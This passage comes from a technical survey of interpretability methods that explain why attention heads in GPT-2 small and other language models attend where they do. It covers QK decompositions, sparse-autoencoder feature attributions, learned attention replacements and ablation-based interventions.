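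To trace a circuit, the method measures how far each earlier head's output points along the directions that remain after discarding the noise directions. It keeps the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total, then repeats the process from those heads. With all 64 directions, many heads appeared to contribute to Head 9.9's query, and the known connections did not stand out. Discarding the noise directions made Head 8.6 stand out clearly and inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 visible.

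Franco and Crovella started their trace at Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which copy the right name to the output. The most frequent connections linked 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in the previously published circuit that the trace could have reached (precision 0.52, recall 0.69). Some of the unmatched heads may be real parts of the circuit that the earlier study missed. For example, the full trace includes Head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds Heads 4.11 and 8.6. Removing its signals affected the model's answers.

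The method's main weakness is that it explains the raw score, so a direction that adds the same amount to every source token's score can count as part of the signal even though it has no effect on attention. For example, the enlarged QK matrix includes the key bias, which cannot change the pattern. The method also ignores strongly negative terms, which Franco and Crovella found important in determining when a head does not attend.

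### Relative attention as a stand-in for softmax

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defined the problem more carefully. Its method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for a small set of components and a small set of directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written in those directions.

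Softmax makes this difficult because a component's effect on an attention weight depends on all the other contributions. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a conference poster for the same work, replace the weight with a quantity they call relative attention. It is a token's score minus the average score of its rivals:

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m\neq j} s_{im},$$

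where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. In the example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first token's relative attention is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The component that added 2 to the first score alone contributes 2 to this, and the one that added 2 to every score contributes nothing.

Relative attention is linear, so it splits exactly across components and directions. It is positive whenever a token receives more than $1/n$ of the attention, the share it would get if the head attended equally to all $n$ tokens. So if removing contributions brings a token's relative attention down to zero, the token gets at most $1/n$ of the attention.

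A token can have high relative attention and still receive little weight. If the scores are 1, 3 and −9, the first token's relative attention is 4, but its weight is only 0.12 because the second token's score is higher. The average counts the other tokens' scores equally, even when one is too low to have much effect on the weights. A component that lowered the third score from −9 to −12 would add 1.5 to the first token's relative attention and barely change the weights, yet ACC could include it in its explanation.

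ACC first finds the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the relative attention, then the smallest set of components that wrote enough in those directions. Like the first method, it needs only one run of the model and no comparison text. Franco and Crovella report that the resulting signals occupy few dimensions and that changing them affects the model's answers. They also found signals that many heads share, some of which direct attention to the first token.

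### Components and directions together

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces the third method, ACC++, to remove spurious connections from ACC's graphs. ACC++ makes two main changes to ACC.

The first was to choose components and directions together, treating each combination of a component and a direction as a separate candidate. For Head 9.9, that makes 119 × 64 = 7,616 candidates at the destination and the same number at the source. Suppose component A matters only for what it writes in direction 1, and component B only for what it writes in direction 2. ACC would select both components and both directions, so it would also include what A writes in direction 2 and what B writes in direction 1. ACC++ can exclude those two combinations.

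The second change was to measure each candidate's effect on the attention weight itself, using a technique called integrated gradients. The calculation starts from a head that attends equally to every token and gradually scales its scores up to their real values. Let $p_m(t)$ be the weight on token $m$ when the scores are at a fraction $t$ of their full size, and let $c_m$ be the candidate's contribution to token $m$'s score. The candidate's credit for the attention on token $j$ is

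$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_m p_m(t)\,c_m\Big)\,dt .$$

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to token $j$'s score with the average amount it adds across tokens, weighted by the attention each token receives. A candidate that adds the same amount to every token's score gets no credit, and other tokens that receive almost no attention barely affect the result.

In the three-token example, integrated gradients give a credit of 0.43 to the component that added 2 to the first score. Removing that component actually lowers the weight by 0.42. An ordinary gradient, calculated only at the final scores, would predict a fall of 0.26 because of saturation, which also affects saliency methods and which integrated gradients largely avoid.

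ACC++ then removes candidates one at a time, starting with the highest credit, and recalculates the attention weight after each removal until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is $2.5/n$, so at the sixteenth token of a prompt the weight must fall below about 0.16. Franco and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 by looking for a bend in the distribution of attention weights, which they describe as a heuristic. A lower factor would produce larger graphs.

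ACC++ runs this search separately for the destination and the source, leaving the other side unchanged. On the source side, it removes a component's contribution along a direction from every source token at once, so the component gets credit only for favoring one token over the others. To build a graph for a whole prompt, ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the right answer's logit. It finds the signals behind each head's attention, then repeats the search for every head that sent a signal.

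The candidates' contributions in these graphs add up exactly to the attention scores, but the search calculates their credits only once, so it may not find the smallest possible set. The search "removes" a candidate by recalculating one head's softmax with the rest of the run held fixed, which does not show how the model would behave if someone deleted that signal and reran the model.

### How much smaller the graphs are

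Each node in these graphs is a component at a particular token, and each edge is a signal that helped cause a head's attention. Franco and colleagues compared ACC and ACC++ on three tasks in GPT-2 small:

| Task | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
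| Choosing a later year ("greater than") | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

The number of edges fell by between 76% and 89%, and most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction. ACC++ could therefore explain the attention without many of the connections in ACC's graphs.

Part of the reduction may come from ACC++ stopping earlier. ACC removes contributions until relative attention reaches zero, which guarantees a weight of at most $1/n$. ACC++ can stop as soon as the weight is below $2.5/n$. A comparison with the same stopping point would show how much of the reduction comes from the better accounting.

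The smaller graphs, which omit most of the edges, match previously published circuits about as well as ACC's graphs do. They also overlap substantially with the circuits found by patching methods, which replace parts of one run with values from another. This agreement supports the choice of components more than the choice of directions, because the published circuits list components and connections but not directions.

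In a separate test, removing the signals that ACC++ had selected affected performance on IOI more than removing random ones did, although the edited vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.

### How many signals have a readable meaning

Franco and colleagues also tried to describe the signals in words. They collected 13,406 signals from 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, and searched 10,000 texts from the Pile for pairs of tokens that strongly matched each signal. A language model read the 40 strongest examples and wrote a short description. A language model judge then decided whether the description fitted each of 40 passages, 20 strong examples and 20 random ones.

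A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong examples. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

This is a fairly low standard. The median accuracy in GPT-2 was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In another study, features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained specifically to find interpretable directions, scored 0.76. The median recall in GPT-2 was 0.85 and the median precision was 0.68, which suggests that a typical description fitted about 17 of the 20 strong examples but also around 8 of the 20 random ones. Many descriptions therefore capture something real about a signal but are too broad to identify its exact meaning.

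The descriptions can still be useful for comparing circuits. For example, Franco and colleagues used them to show that Head 9.9 receives different signals depending on which name comes first.

### Do features line up with singular directions?

All three methods assume that the singular directions of the QK matrix correspond to features, meaning the properties of a token that the head responds to. This assumption may be wrong, because singular directions are always perpendicular to each other and a model's features need not be.

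Suppose a head responds equally strongly to two features whose destination vectors are 60 degrees apart and whose source vectors are perpendicular. The singular directions at the destination are then the sum and difference of the two feature vectors, and neither is a feature. A match on the first feature alone is split into two terms, which contribute 75% and 25% of the score. The SVD can also fail to recover two perpendicular features if they are equally strong, because it then has no unique solution.

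*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studied when a head's singular vectors should align with features. The experiments began with a toy model that had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them. Without an attention head, the model represented the features as 10 pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the destination and another at the source. Its QK matrix developed a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors matched the directions of the two features. Those features also became perpendicular to all the others.

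They proved a more general result for a head that has to detect one pair of features, $x$ at the destination and $y$ at the source. After training, the QK matrix has only one piece, and its directions are proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_Y^{-1}y .$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ describes the spread of the features that can occur at the destination, and $\Sigma_Y$ does the same for the source. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular directions match $x$ and $y$ exactly. Otherwise, the singular directions tilt away from the crowded parts of the space. The tilt helps the head avoid responding to the wrong features, but the direction the head tests for can then differ from the direction in which the model writes the feature.

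The alignment study estimated how unevenly GPT-2's features are spread, using directions from sparse autoencoders as a substitute for the true features, and then made the toy model's features similarly uneven. Near the most uneven level found in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular directions was still above 0.75. This is much better than no alignment, but a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, and a single direction at that angle would capture only 56% of a feature's squared length.

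With several pairs of features, alignment also requires the features to be nearly perpendicular. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, one head had to detect 20 pairs of features, and it aligned with all 40. Each pair had a different target strength, which avoided ties in the SVD.

It is less clear that this would happen in GPT-2. The toy features became perpendicular because the model had to reconstruct them, and overlapping features made reconstruction harder. GPT-2 learns only to predict the next token, and many of its heads read the same features, while the study considered one head at a time. When the toy head had more features to detect than dimensions, some features had to share a direction, although most singular directions still aligned.

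Because GPT-2's true features are unknown, Franco and colleagues could only test indirectly whether singular directions match features. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present in a pair of tokens, a few directions should account for most of the attention. They checked this in Pythia-160M, whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. In the heads used for IOI, the number of directions needed to account for relative attention fell during training, typically to between one and four.

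A few dominant singular values could not explain this sparsity, because the largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. Randomly rotating the singular directions while keeping the singular values the same eliminated the increase in sparsity. In GPT-2, most of the heads examined on 128 IOI prompts also needed only a few directions.

The rotation test is good evidence that singular directions are better than arbitrary ones, but it does not show that each direction is a feature, since sparsity could have other causes. Features in language models often point in broadly similar directions, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular directions may match that common direction instead of any particular feature. Singular directions therefore seem a reasonable first guess at what a head responds to, but a label for one may describe a mixture of features. The main alternative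 is to learn the features from data first, and Anthropic (2025) has extended that approach to attention.

### Explaining attention without explaining the answer

A signal can cause a head to attend to a token without helping the model answer correctly. Franco and Crovella found an example in Head 9.6, one of the heads that copy names. They removed the signals behind its attention, but only from that head's input. The head's attention scores fell as expected, but the model's preference for the right name increased roughly in proportion.

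When Franco and Crovella removed the same signals at the heads that wrote them, so that every later component lost them, the model's preference for the right name decreased. For most other heads, removing the incoming signals made the answer worse under both kinds of edit. They suggest that Head 9.6 may have a different role from the other name-copying heads. Tracing the attention alone would not have shown that reducing it could improve the answer.

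ACC++ can also show that an MLP sent a signal to a head, but it cannot trace what led the MLP to write that signal. For example, when Gemma-2 2B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace shows the MLP in layer 17 writing a signal at "is" that makes a later head attend to "Dallas", but not what caused the MLP to write it.

ACC++ graphs also omit values. Every edge leads to a head's query or key, so the graph explains where a head attends but not how earlier components shaped the information it copied. This matters for IOI because the heads that detect the repeated name act mainly on the inhibition heads' values.

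### UNPACK

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduced UNPACK, a method that covers both of these routes. It also uses a single run, but it starts with the logit of the predicted token and passes credit backwards until it reaches the input tokens. At an attention head, it divides the credit equally among the queries, keys and values, then shares each third among the components that contributed to it. At an MLP, it divides the credit first among the neurons and then among the components that fed each neuron. The equal thirds are a convention and do not measure how much each route matters.

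UNPACK was tested on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small to see whether it recovered three connections already established by patching experiments. In the queries of the name-copying heads, inhibition heads appeared every time, with a median rank of 1 among earlier heads. In the keys of the same heads, they appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. In the inhibition heads' values, UNPACK found the heads that detect repeated names, and in the induction heads' keys it found previous-token heads, each in at least 95% of cases.

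These rankings left out heads in layer 0, which received a lot of credit on every prompt. To investigate, Chen and colleagues ran UNPACK on similar prompts in which no name was repeated. Components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while layer-0 components appeared almost as often as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing to the result whatever the task.

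The way UNPACK divides credit may be part of the reason. It measures how strongly a component affects a head's attention pattern by the standard deviation of that component's contributions across the source tokens, which is zero if the component raises every score equally. But when it traces credit back through queries and keys, it divides the raw score for one pair of tokens, so a component that raises every score equally can receive credit even though it has no effect on where the head attends.

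Comparing the results with a second set of prompts exposed the problem in IOI, but this is less convenient than working from a single run. It also requires prompts that remove the task and change little else, and Chen and colleagues had none for the greater-than task.

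## Explaining attention scores with learned features

A trace may show that Head 7.9 wrote something at the final "to" that made Head 9.9 attend to "Mary", but reveal little about what Head 7.9 wrote. Head 7.9 can write different things on different texts, and its output on one text may carry several pieces of information. Singular directions divide that output more finely, but a single direction can still mix several properties. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide parts that are easier to name, because they are learned from the vectors the model produces on real text.

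An SAE rewrites an internal vector $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_p f_p\, d_p + \varepsilon .$$

Each feature $p$ has a fixed direction $d_p$ and a strength $f_p$, which is zero or positive and depends on the text. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises the error and the total strength of the features, so only a few of the many thousands are active at any token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. If it is active only on tokens that follow "Web", they might label it "previous token was 'Web'".

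GPT-2 small already has a public set of these features. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), most researchers use the SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream, which provide 24,576 automatically labelled features at each of the 12 layers.

### What GPT-2's attention layers write

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trained an SAE for every attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each SAE takes the concatenated outputs of the layer's 12 heads before multiplication by $W_O$, a vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, so a feature can draw on several heads. Each feature direction divides into 12 slices, one per head, and the norm of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature.

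About 15 to 20 features were usually active at a token. To test the reconstructions, Kissane and colleagues substituted them for the real outputs in the running model. Deleting a layer's output makes the model's predictions worse, and the reconstructions avoided 76% to 99% of that damage, depending on the layer. They then inspected 30 features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable on average. Layer 8, which contains two of the inhibition heads, had the lowest results on both measures, with 76% of the damage avoided and 60% of features judged interpretable. Because the sample was small, the 18 of 30 features judged interpretable in layer 8 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 77%.

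Kissane and colleagues also used the features to survey all 144 heads, examining the ten features that each head wrote most strongly. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. For example, the features of Head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. The researchers checked this without the SAE by removing heads and measuring predictions on test texts for each task. Removing Head 10.2 hurt predictions more than removing any other head in layer 10.

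Features also distinguished two heads that seemed to do the same thing. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The features of Head 5.1 mostly involved longer matches, where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before. Kissane and colleagues changed the earlier of the two matching tokens in real examples of such matches, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while Head 5.5's was still 0.43.

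To find out where a feature came from, they used a method called recursive direct feature attribution. Biases aside, a feature's strength at token $i$, before the SAE sets negative values to zero, is

$$f_i = \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\; v^h_j\, w_h^\top ,$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight on token $j$, $v^h_j$ is its value there, and $w_h$ is the part of the feature's detector that reads head $h$. The sum shows which source tokens and heads supplied the feature. The value at the most important source token is a linear function of the residual stream there, once the LayerNorm scale is fixed, so it splits in turn into contributions from earlier components and earlier attention features. Repeating these steps leads back towards the input. The method stops at MLPs, whose nonlinearity breaks the sum.

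This procedure traces values and takes the attention weights as given. It can show that a feature came from "Mary" through Head 9.9, but not why Head 9.9 attended to "Mary". Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation. Explaining the attention requires splitting the attention score too.

### Multiplying out the score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the split of a score into features "QK attributions". They write the residual stream at both the destination $i$ and the source $j$ as features, a bias and an error. With the LayerNorm scale from that run already applied, the score is

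$$8\,s_{ij} = \Big(\sum_p f_{i,p}\,d_p + b + \varepsilon_i\Big)\, W_Q W_K^\top\, \Big(\sum_q f_{j,q}\,d_q + b + \varepsilon_j\Big)^{\!\top} .$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of features,

$$f_{i,p}\; f_{j,q}\; \big(d_p\, W_Q W_K^\top\, d_q^\top\big),$$

plus terms that involve a bias or an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. (In GPT-2, the destination-side bias must also include the head's query bias.) The factor in brackets depends only on the weights and the dictionary of features, so it is the same for every text. A dictionary of 24,576 features allows about 604 million pairs, but a pair contributes only if both of its features are active. With 50 active features at each token, there are 2,500 pairs to sort by size.

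Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, and not to GPT-2. A year earlier, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had calculated the same kind of feature-pair terms in GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. One of their texts mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", Head 5.1 attends to the earlier "M", and the model predicts "M" again. The largest terms in the attention score mostly paired a feature for "Web" at the destination with a feature for "previous token was 'Web'" at the source. That source feature came mainly through Head 2.2, which attends to the previous token.

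Another head in the study, 1.1, attends to square brackets regardless of the current token. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to one of the head's biases, so a list of feature pairs alone would not have explained it.

They also used transcoders to trace through the MLPs. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features replace the MLP's neurons. The weight connecting an earlier feature to a transcoder feature is the same on every text, so the trace can continue where recursive direct feature attribution has to stop. However, the trace then describes the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP.

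### Why Haiku says "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier trace by the same group held attention fixed and showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but that link shows only that the model copied the name.

Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to find the missing step. In the heads that carried "Sally" forward, they found two kinds of match between the second "Aunt" and the first "Sally". One responds to names in general, and the other specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. The word "Sally" doesn't imply an aunt or uncle, so the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature must come from somewhere else. Tracing back further, they found heads that attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. These heads' attention scores came mostly from a first-name feature at "Sally"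 matching a feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by scaling the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the heads that mattered most, about 3–10% of all heads. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. This is good evidence that the features direct attention, since the edit didn't change the values those heads copy. They seem to have needed so many heads partly because of self-repair, where later heads compensate for those that stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by editing fewer than half as many.

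One label rarely explains a whole attention score. For example, if the aunt has a longer name, such as "Mary Sue", the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the destination matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the source, and aunt-or-uncle features match each other separately. The crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. The destination-side bias also makes the heads attend more to names in general. Kamath and colleagues left out position, although it must matter when a text mentions several aunts.

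### Head loadings

A QK attribution explains one head's score between two tokens, so a researcher first has to know which heads are worth examining. Kamath and colleagues measure this with head loadings. Suppose feature $s$ at token $j$ influences feature $t$ at token $i$ in the next layer. The part of that influence that passes through head $h$ is

$$f_s\, f_t\; A^h_{ij}\; \big(d_s\, W_V^h W_O^h\, d_t^\top\big).$$

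The loading is large if both features are strong, the head attends from $i$ to $j$, and its OV matrix turns the direction of $s$ into the direction of $t$.

The calculation works only between neighbouring layers. Over several layers, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so choosing one head or none at each layer gives 13⁵ = 371,293 chains over five layers, without counting the choice of tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by using SAE features at every layer, so that each link crosses one attention layer, but they lose the fixed connections through MLPs that transcoders provide.

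Loadings can reveal differences that features alone do not. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features at "banana" feed a judgement at the colour word, but those features do not explain why the judgements differ. The loadings show that the connection runs through one set of heads when the colour fits and another when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

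In GPT-2, the list of heads can be too long to be useful. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that dozens of heads can contribute to a single link between features. They trained GPT-2 small further to use as few attention connections as possible, until only 0.22% remained active. Its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and each link between features ran through far fewer heads. But the result is a different model, so an explanation of its attention may not hold for the original GPT-2.

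### Competition between tokens

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not how the scores' relative sizes determine the attention pattern, so a feature pair that raises every token's score equally can still rank near the top. Researchers can see the terms for all the other tokens, including negative terms, but have to look through them by hand. QK attributions are linear, so one could subtract the average over the other tokens, as Franco and Crovella do with relative attention, but Kamath and colleagues do not report trying this.

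Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, show that competition between tokens for a head's attention affects features in GPT-2 small from the first layer. They trained an SAE on each head's output and tried to predict when its features would be active, using rules about pairs of input features. A typical rule is that one layer-0 feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Another layer-0 feature seems to detect web addresses, because it responds to "com" after "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws the head's attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. This effect can't be seen in the examples that activate the feature most strongly, because they don't contain "twitter".

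More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such a distractor. To check that distractors have a real effect, Friedman and colleagues added distracting words to the start of texts that should activate a feature. Each extra copy weakened the feature's activation further.

Simple pair rules predicted most features fairly well, but the test was easy because it compared each feature's 100 strongest examples with 100 texts where the feature was inactive. Predictions were worse in later layers. The rules also assume that the feature that attracts attention is the one the head copies, which is often untrue. For example, a head may attend to a token because of its position but copy its meaning.

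### Reconstruction error and the choice of dictionary

The error terms matter more for attention scores than the reconstruction results might suggest. A score multiplies two vectors, so if the features capture 90% of what a head reads at each token, the feature pairs account for only 81% of the score. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct all 768 dimensions, while a GPT-2 head reads at most 64 directions for the query and 64 for the key, so a small overall error could still remove much of what one head uses.

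Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem when studying how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question. They found that heads attended to the correct option because of a "correct answer" feature on that option, and confirmed this by moving the feature to other options. When they tried to trace how the model had worked out which answer was correct, error terms hid the information arriving from other tokens.

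The explanation also depends on which SAE the researcher uses. Another SAE might split "name of an aunt or uncle" into two features or merge it with other relatives, which would change the list of pairs without changing the model. Friedman and colleagues accept that features learned from the residual stream may not be the best units for describing attention. Decomposing scores into components avoids both problems, and ACC++ also treats softmax properly, but the components' contributions are harder to name. For GPT-2, it seems sensible to use components to check how much of a score the features leave out, and to use features to form hypotheses about what the components wrote. Interventions can then test these hypotheses, as with "Aunt Sally".

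### Finding directions without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid SAEs by starting from a property they already suspect. Suppose a prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks which box holds the jam. For a head that attends to the right box, they pair its query $q$ with a key $k^+$ that matches on the chosen property and a key $k^-$ that does not. Over many prompts, they calculate

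$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k^+\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k^-\big].$$

Each product is a table of how every entry of the query varies with every entry of the key. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the two kinds of key have in common. The SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in which queries and keys match on the property, one for each large singular value.

In a toy head with known properties, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all of them. With too few, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions and the method got the count wrong.

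Lee and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, but not on GPT-2. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up a single direction in the heads that pick out items of a requested category. For the boxes, matching by order in the list used two or three directions, and matching by the object's identity used nine or ten. Swapping both sets of directions between two boxes' keys moved most of the head's attention from one box to the other. Swapping random directions had almost no effect.

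They also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. The remainder is like an SAE's error, except that it contains everything the researcher did not think to look for. The method therefore works well for testing a specific hypothesis about a head but is much less useful for discovering what the head does.

### Heads on ordinary text

A head may behave differently on ordinary text than on the prompts researchers choose. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) presented a tool for exploring this. It shows a head's attention across a large dataset alongside its QK attributions. They studied heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published a demonstration for Gemma 3 1B, but did not study GPT-2.

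One early head was already known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also joins the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Among years, the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had shown.

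Another head, known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, attends more broadly to whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including the next speaker in a dialogue. The features involved differ from case to case and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one job. The estimate that 90% of GPT-2's heads have several jobs may be too high, because ten features that look unrelated may be cases of one general behaviour.

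The clearest case for examining features is a head that seems to attend to places that don't belong. When a sentence wrongly stated that five cities were all in one country, the head attended most to the one foreign city in 98% of 185 tests. But in a real text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", which looks meaningless on an attention map. QK attribution showed a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

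### Features spread over several heads

All these methods examine one head's attention at a time. If several heads share a job, each head's pattern may look confusing even when their combined behaviour is simple. Researchers call this attention superposition.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multitoken transcoders to look for features spread across attention heads in an 18-layer model. These transcoders detect a feature at the source token, move it with a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and write an output at the destination. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. In a separate test, an SAE trained on two layers' values together needed about half as many active features as two separate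 SAEs, which suggests that some features also extend across layers.

This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a more flexible network usually fits better whether or not the model shares features between heads. Luger and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of such sharing in a real language model. They want a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. A head that performs several functions does not qualify, because it can write each result in a different direction on its own.

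Multitoken transcoders show which tokens a feature moves between, but they use the original attention patterns and so cannot explain them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. With one direction per feature, they could not do this accurately using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features hardly improved it.

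Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns attention patterns of its own. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. In Pythia-160M, a layer's 12 heads became about 6,000, with 64 active at any token. About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to more than one original head. For example, one that predicts repeats of "you" drew almost equally on Heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are recognisable induction heads, however, so they share a function, but not in the hidden way that Luger and colleagues are looking for.

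In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, but their attention is harder to explain. He et al. found that giving Lorsa heads fewer query and key dimensions made the reconstruction much worse, so they kept all 64 dimensions and had groups of 64 heads share the same query and key weights. A Lorsa head therefore has a simple output but a QK matrix as complicated as the original's. Because Lorsa is trained only to match the layer's output, its heads may also attend for different reasons than the original heads. He et al. looked for Lorsa heads linked by Q- or K-composition, which a trace would need to follow, but their early attempts failed. They trained Lorsa on Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither Lorsa nor multitoken transcoders appear to have been tried on GPT-2.

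## Interventions on heads, queries, keys, values and patterns

A decomposition can show that Head 7.9 supplied much of the score behind Head 9.9's attention to "Mary", but not what the model would have done without that contribution. Another component might have supplied the same signal instead, or the model's answer might not have depended on it. To find out, researchers change one value inside the model, recompute everything after it, and measure the difference.

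### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using a method from causal statistics. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. In GPT-2, the treatment is a change to the text, and the mediator is a head or neuron.

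After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is about 13.1. Let $y(t,z)$ be the ratio when the model reads text $t$ but the mediator has the value it would have on text $z$. With $a$ as the nurse text and $b$ as the man text, the effects are

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(b,b)}{y(a,a)}-1,\qquad
\text{direct} = \frac{y(b,a)}{y(a,a)}-1,\qquad
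\text{indirect} = \frac{y(a,b)}{y(a,a)}-1 .$$

The direct effect is measured by changing the text while holding the mediator at its original value, and the indirect effect by changing only the mediator.

To study attention, Vig and colleagues compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" for sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They kept "she" in the text but gave a head the attention weights it would have had for "he". In GPT-2 small, the heads with large indirect effects were mostly in the middle layers, and changing ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The other heads also had effects, but these offset each other because many heads reduced the total.

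### Three kinds of ablation

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that Michel and colleagues ablated each of BERT's 144 heads this way in 2019 and found that most contributed little to performance.

Zero is not a neutral value for a head's output, because a head may write nearly the same vector on every text, and later components can come to depend on that vector as they would on a bias. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, which mapped GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing names, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of texts, which removes whatever varies among those texts and keeps whatever they share.

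The choice of texts to average over therefore matters. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that a name occurs twice. Averaging over their test sentences would have kept it, because each one repeats a name, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

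Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on one other text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the usual argument for it, that zeros and averages can both be far from anything the model produces. For instance, the average of a head's outputs for "Mary" and "John" may not represent any name.

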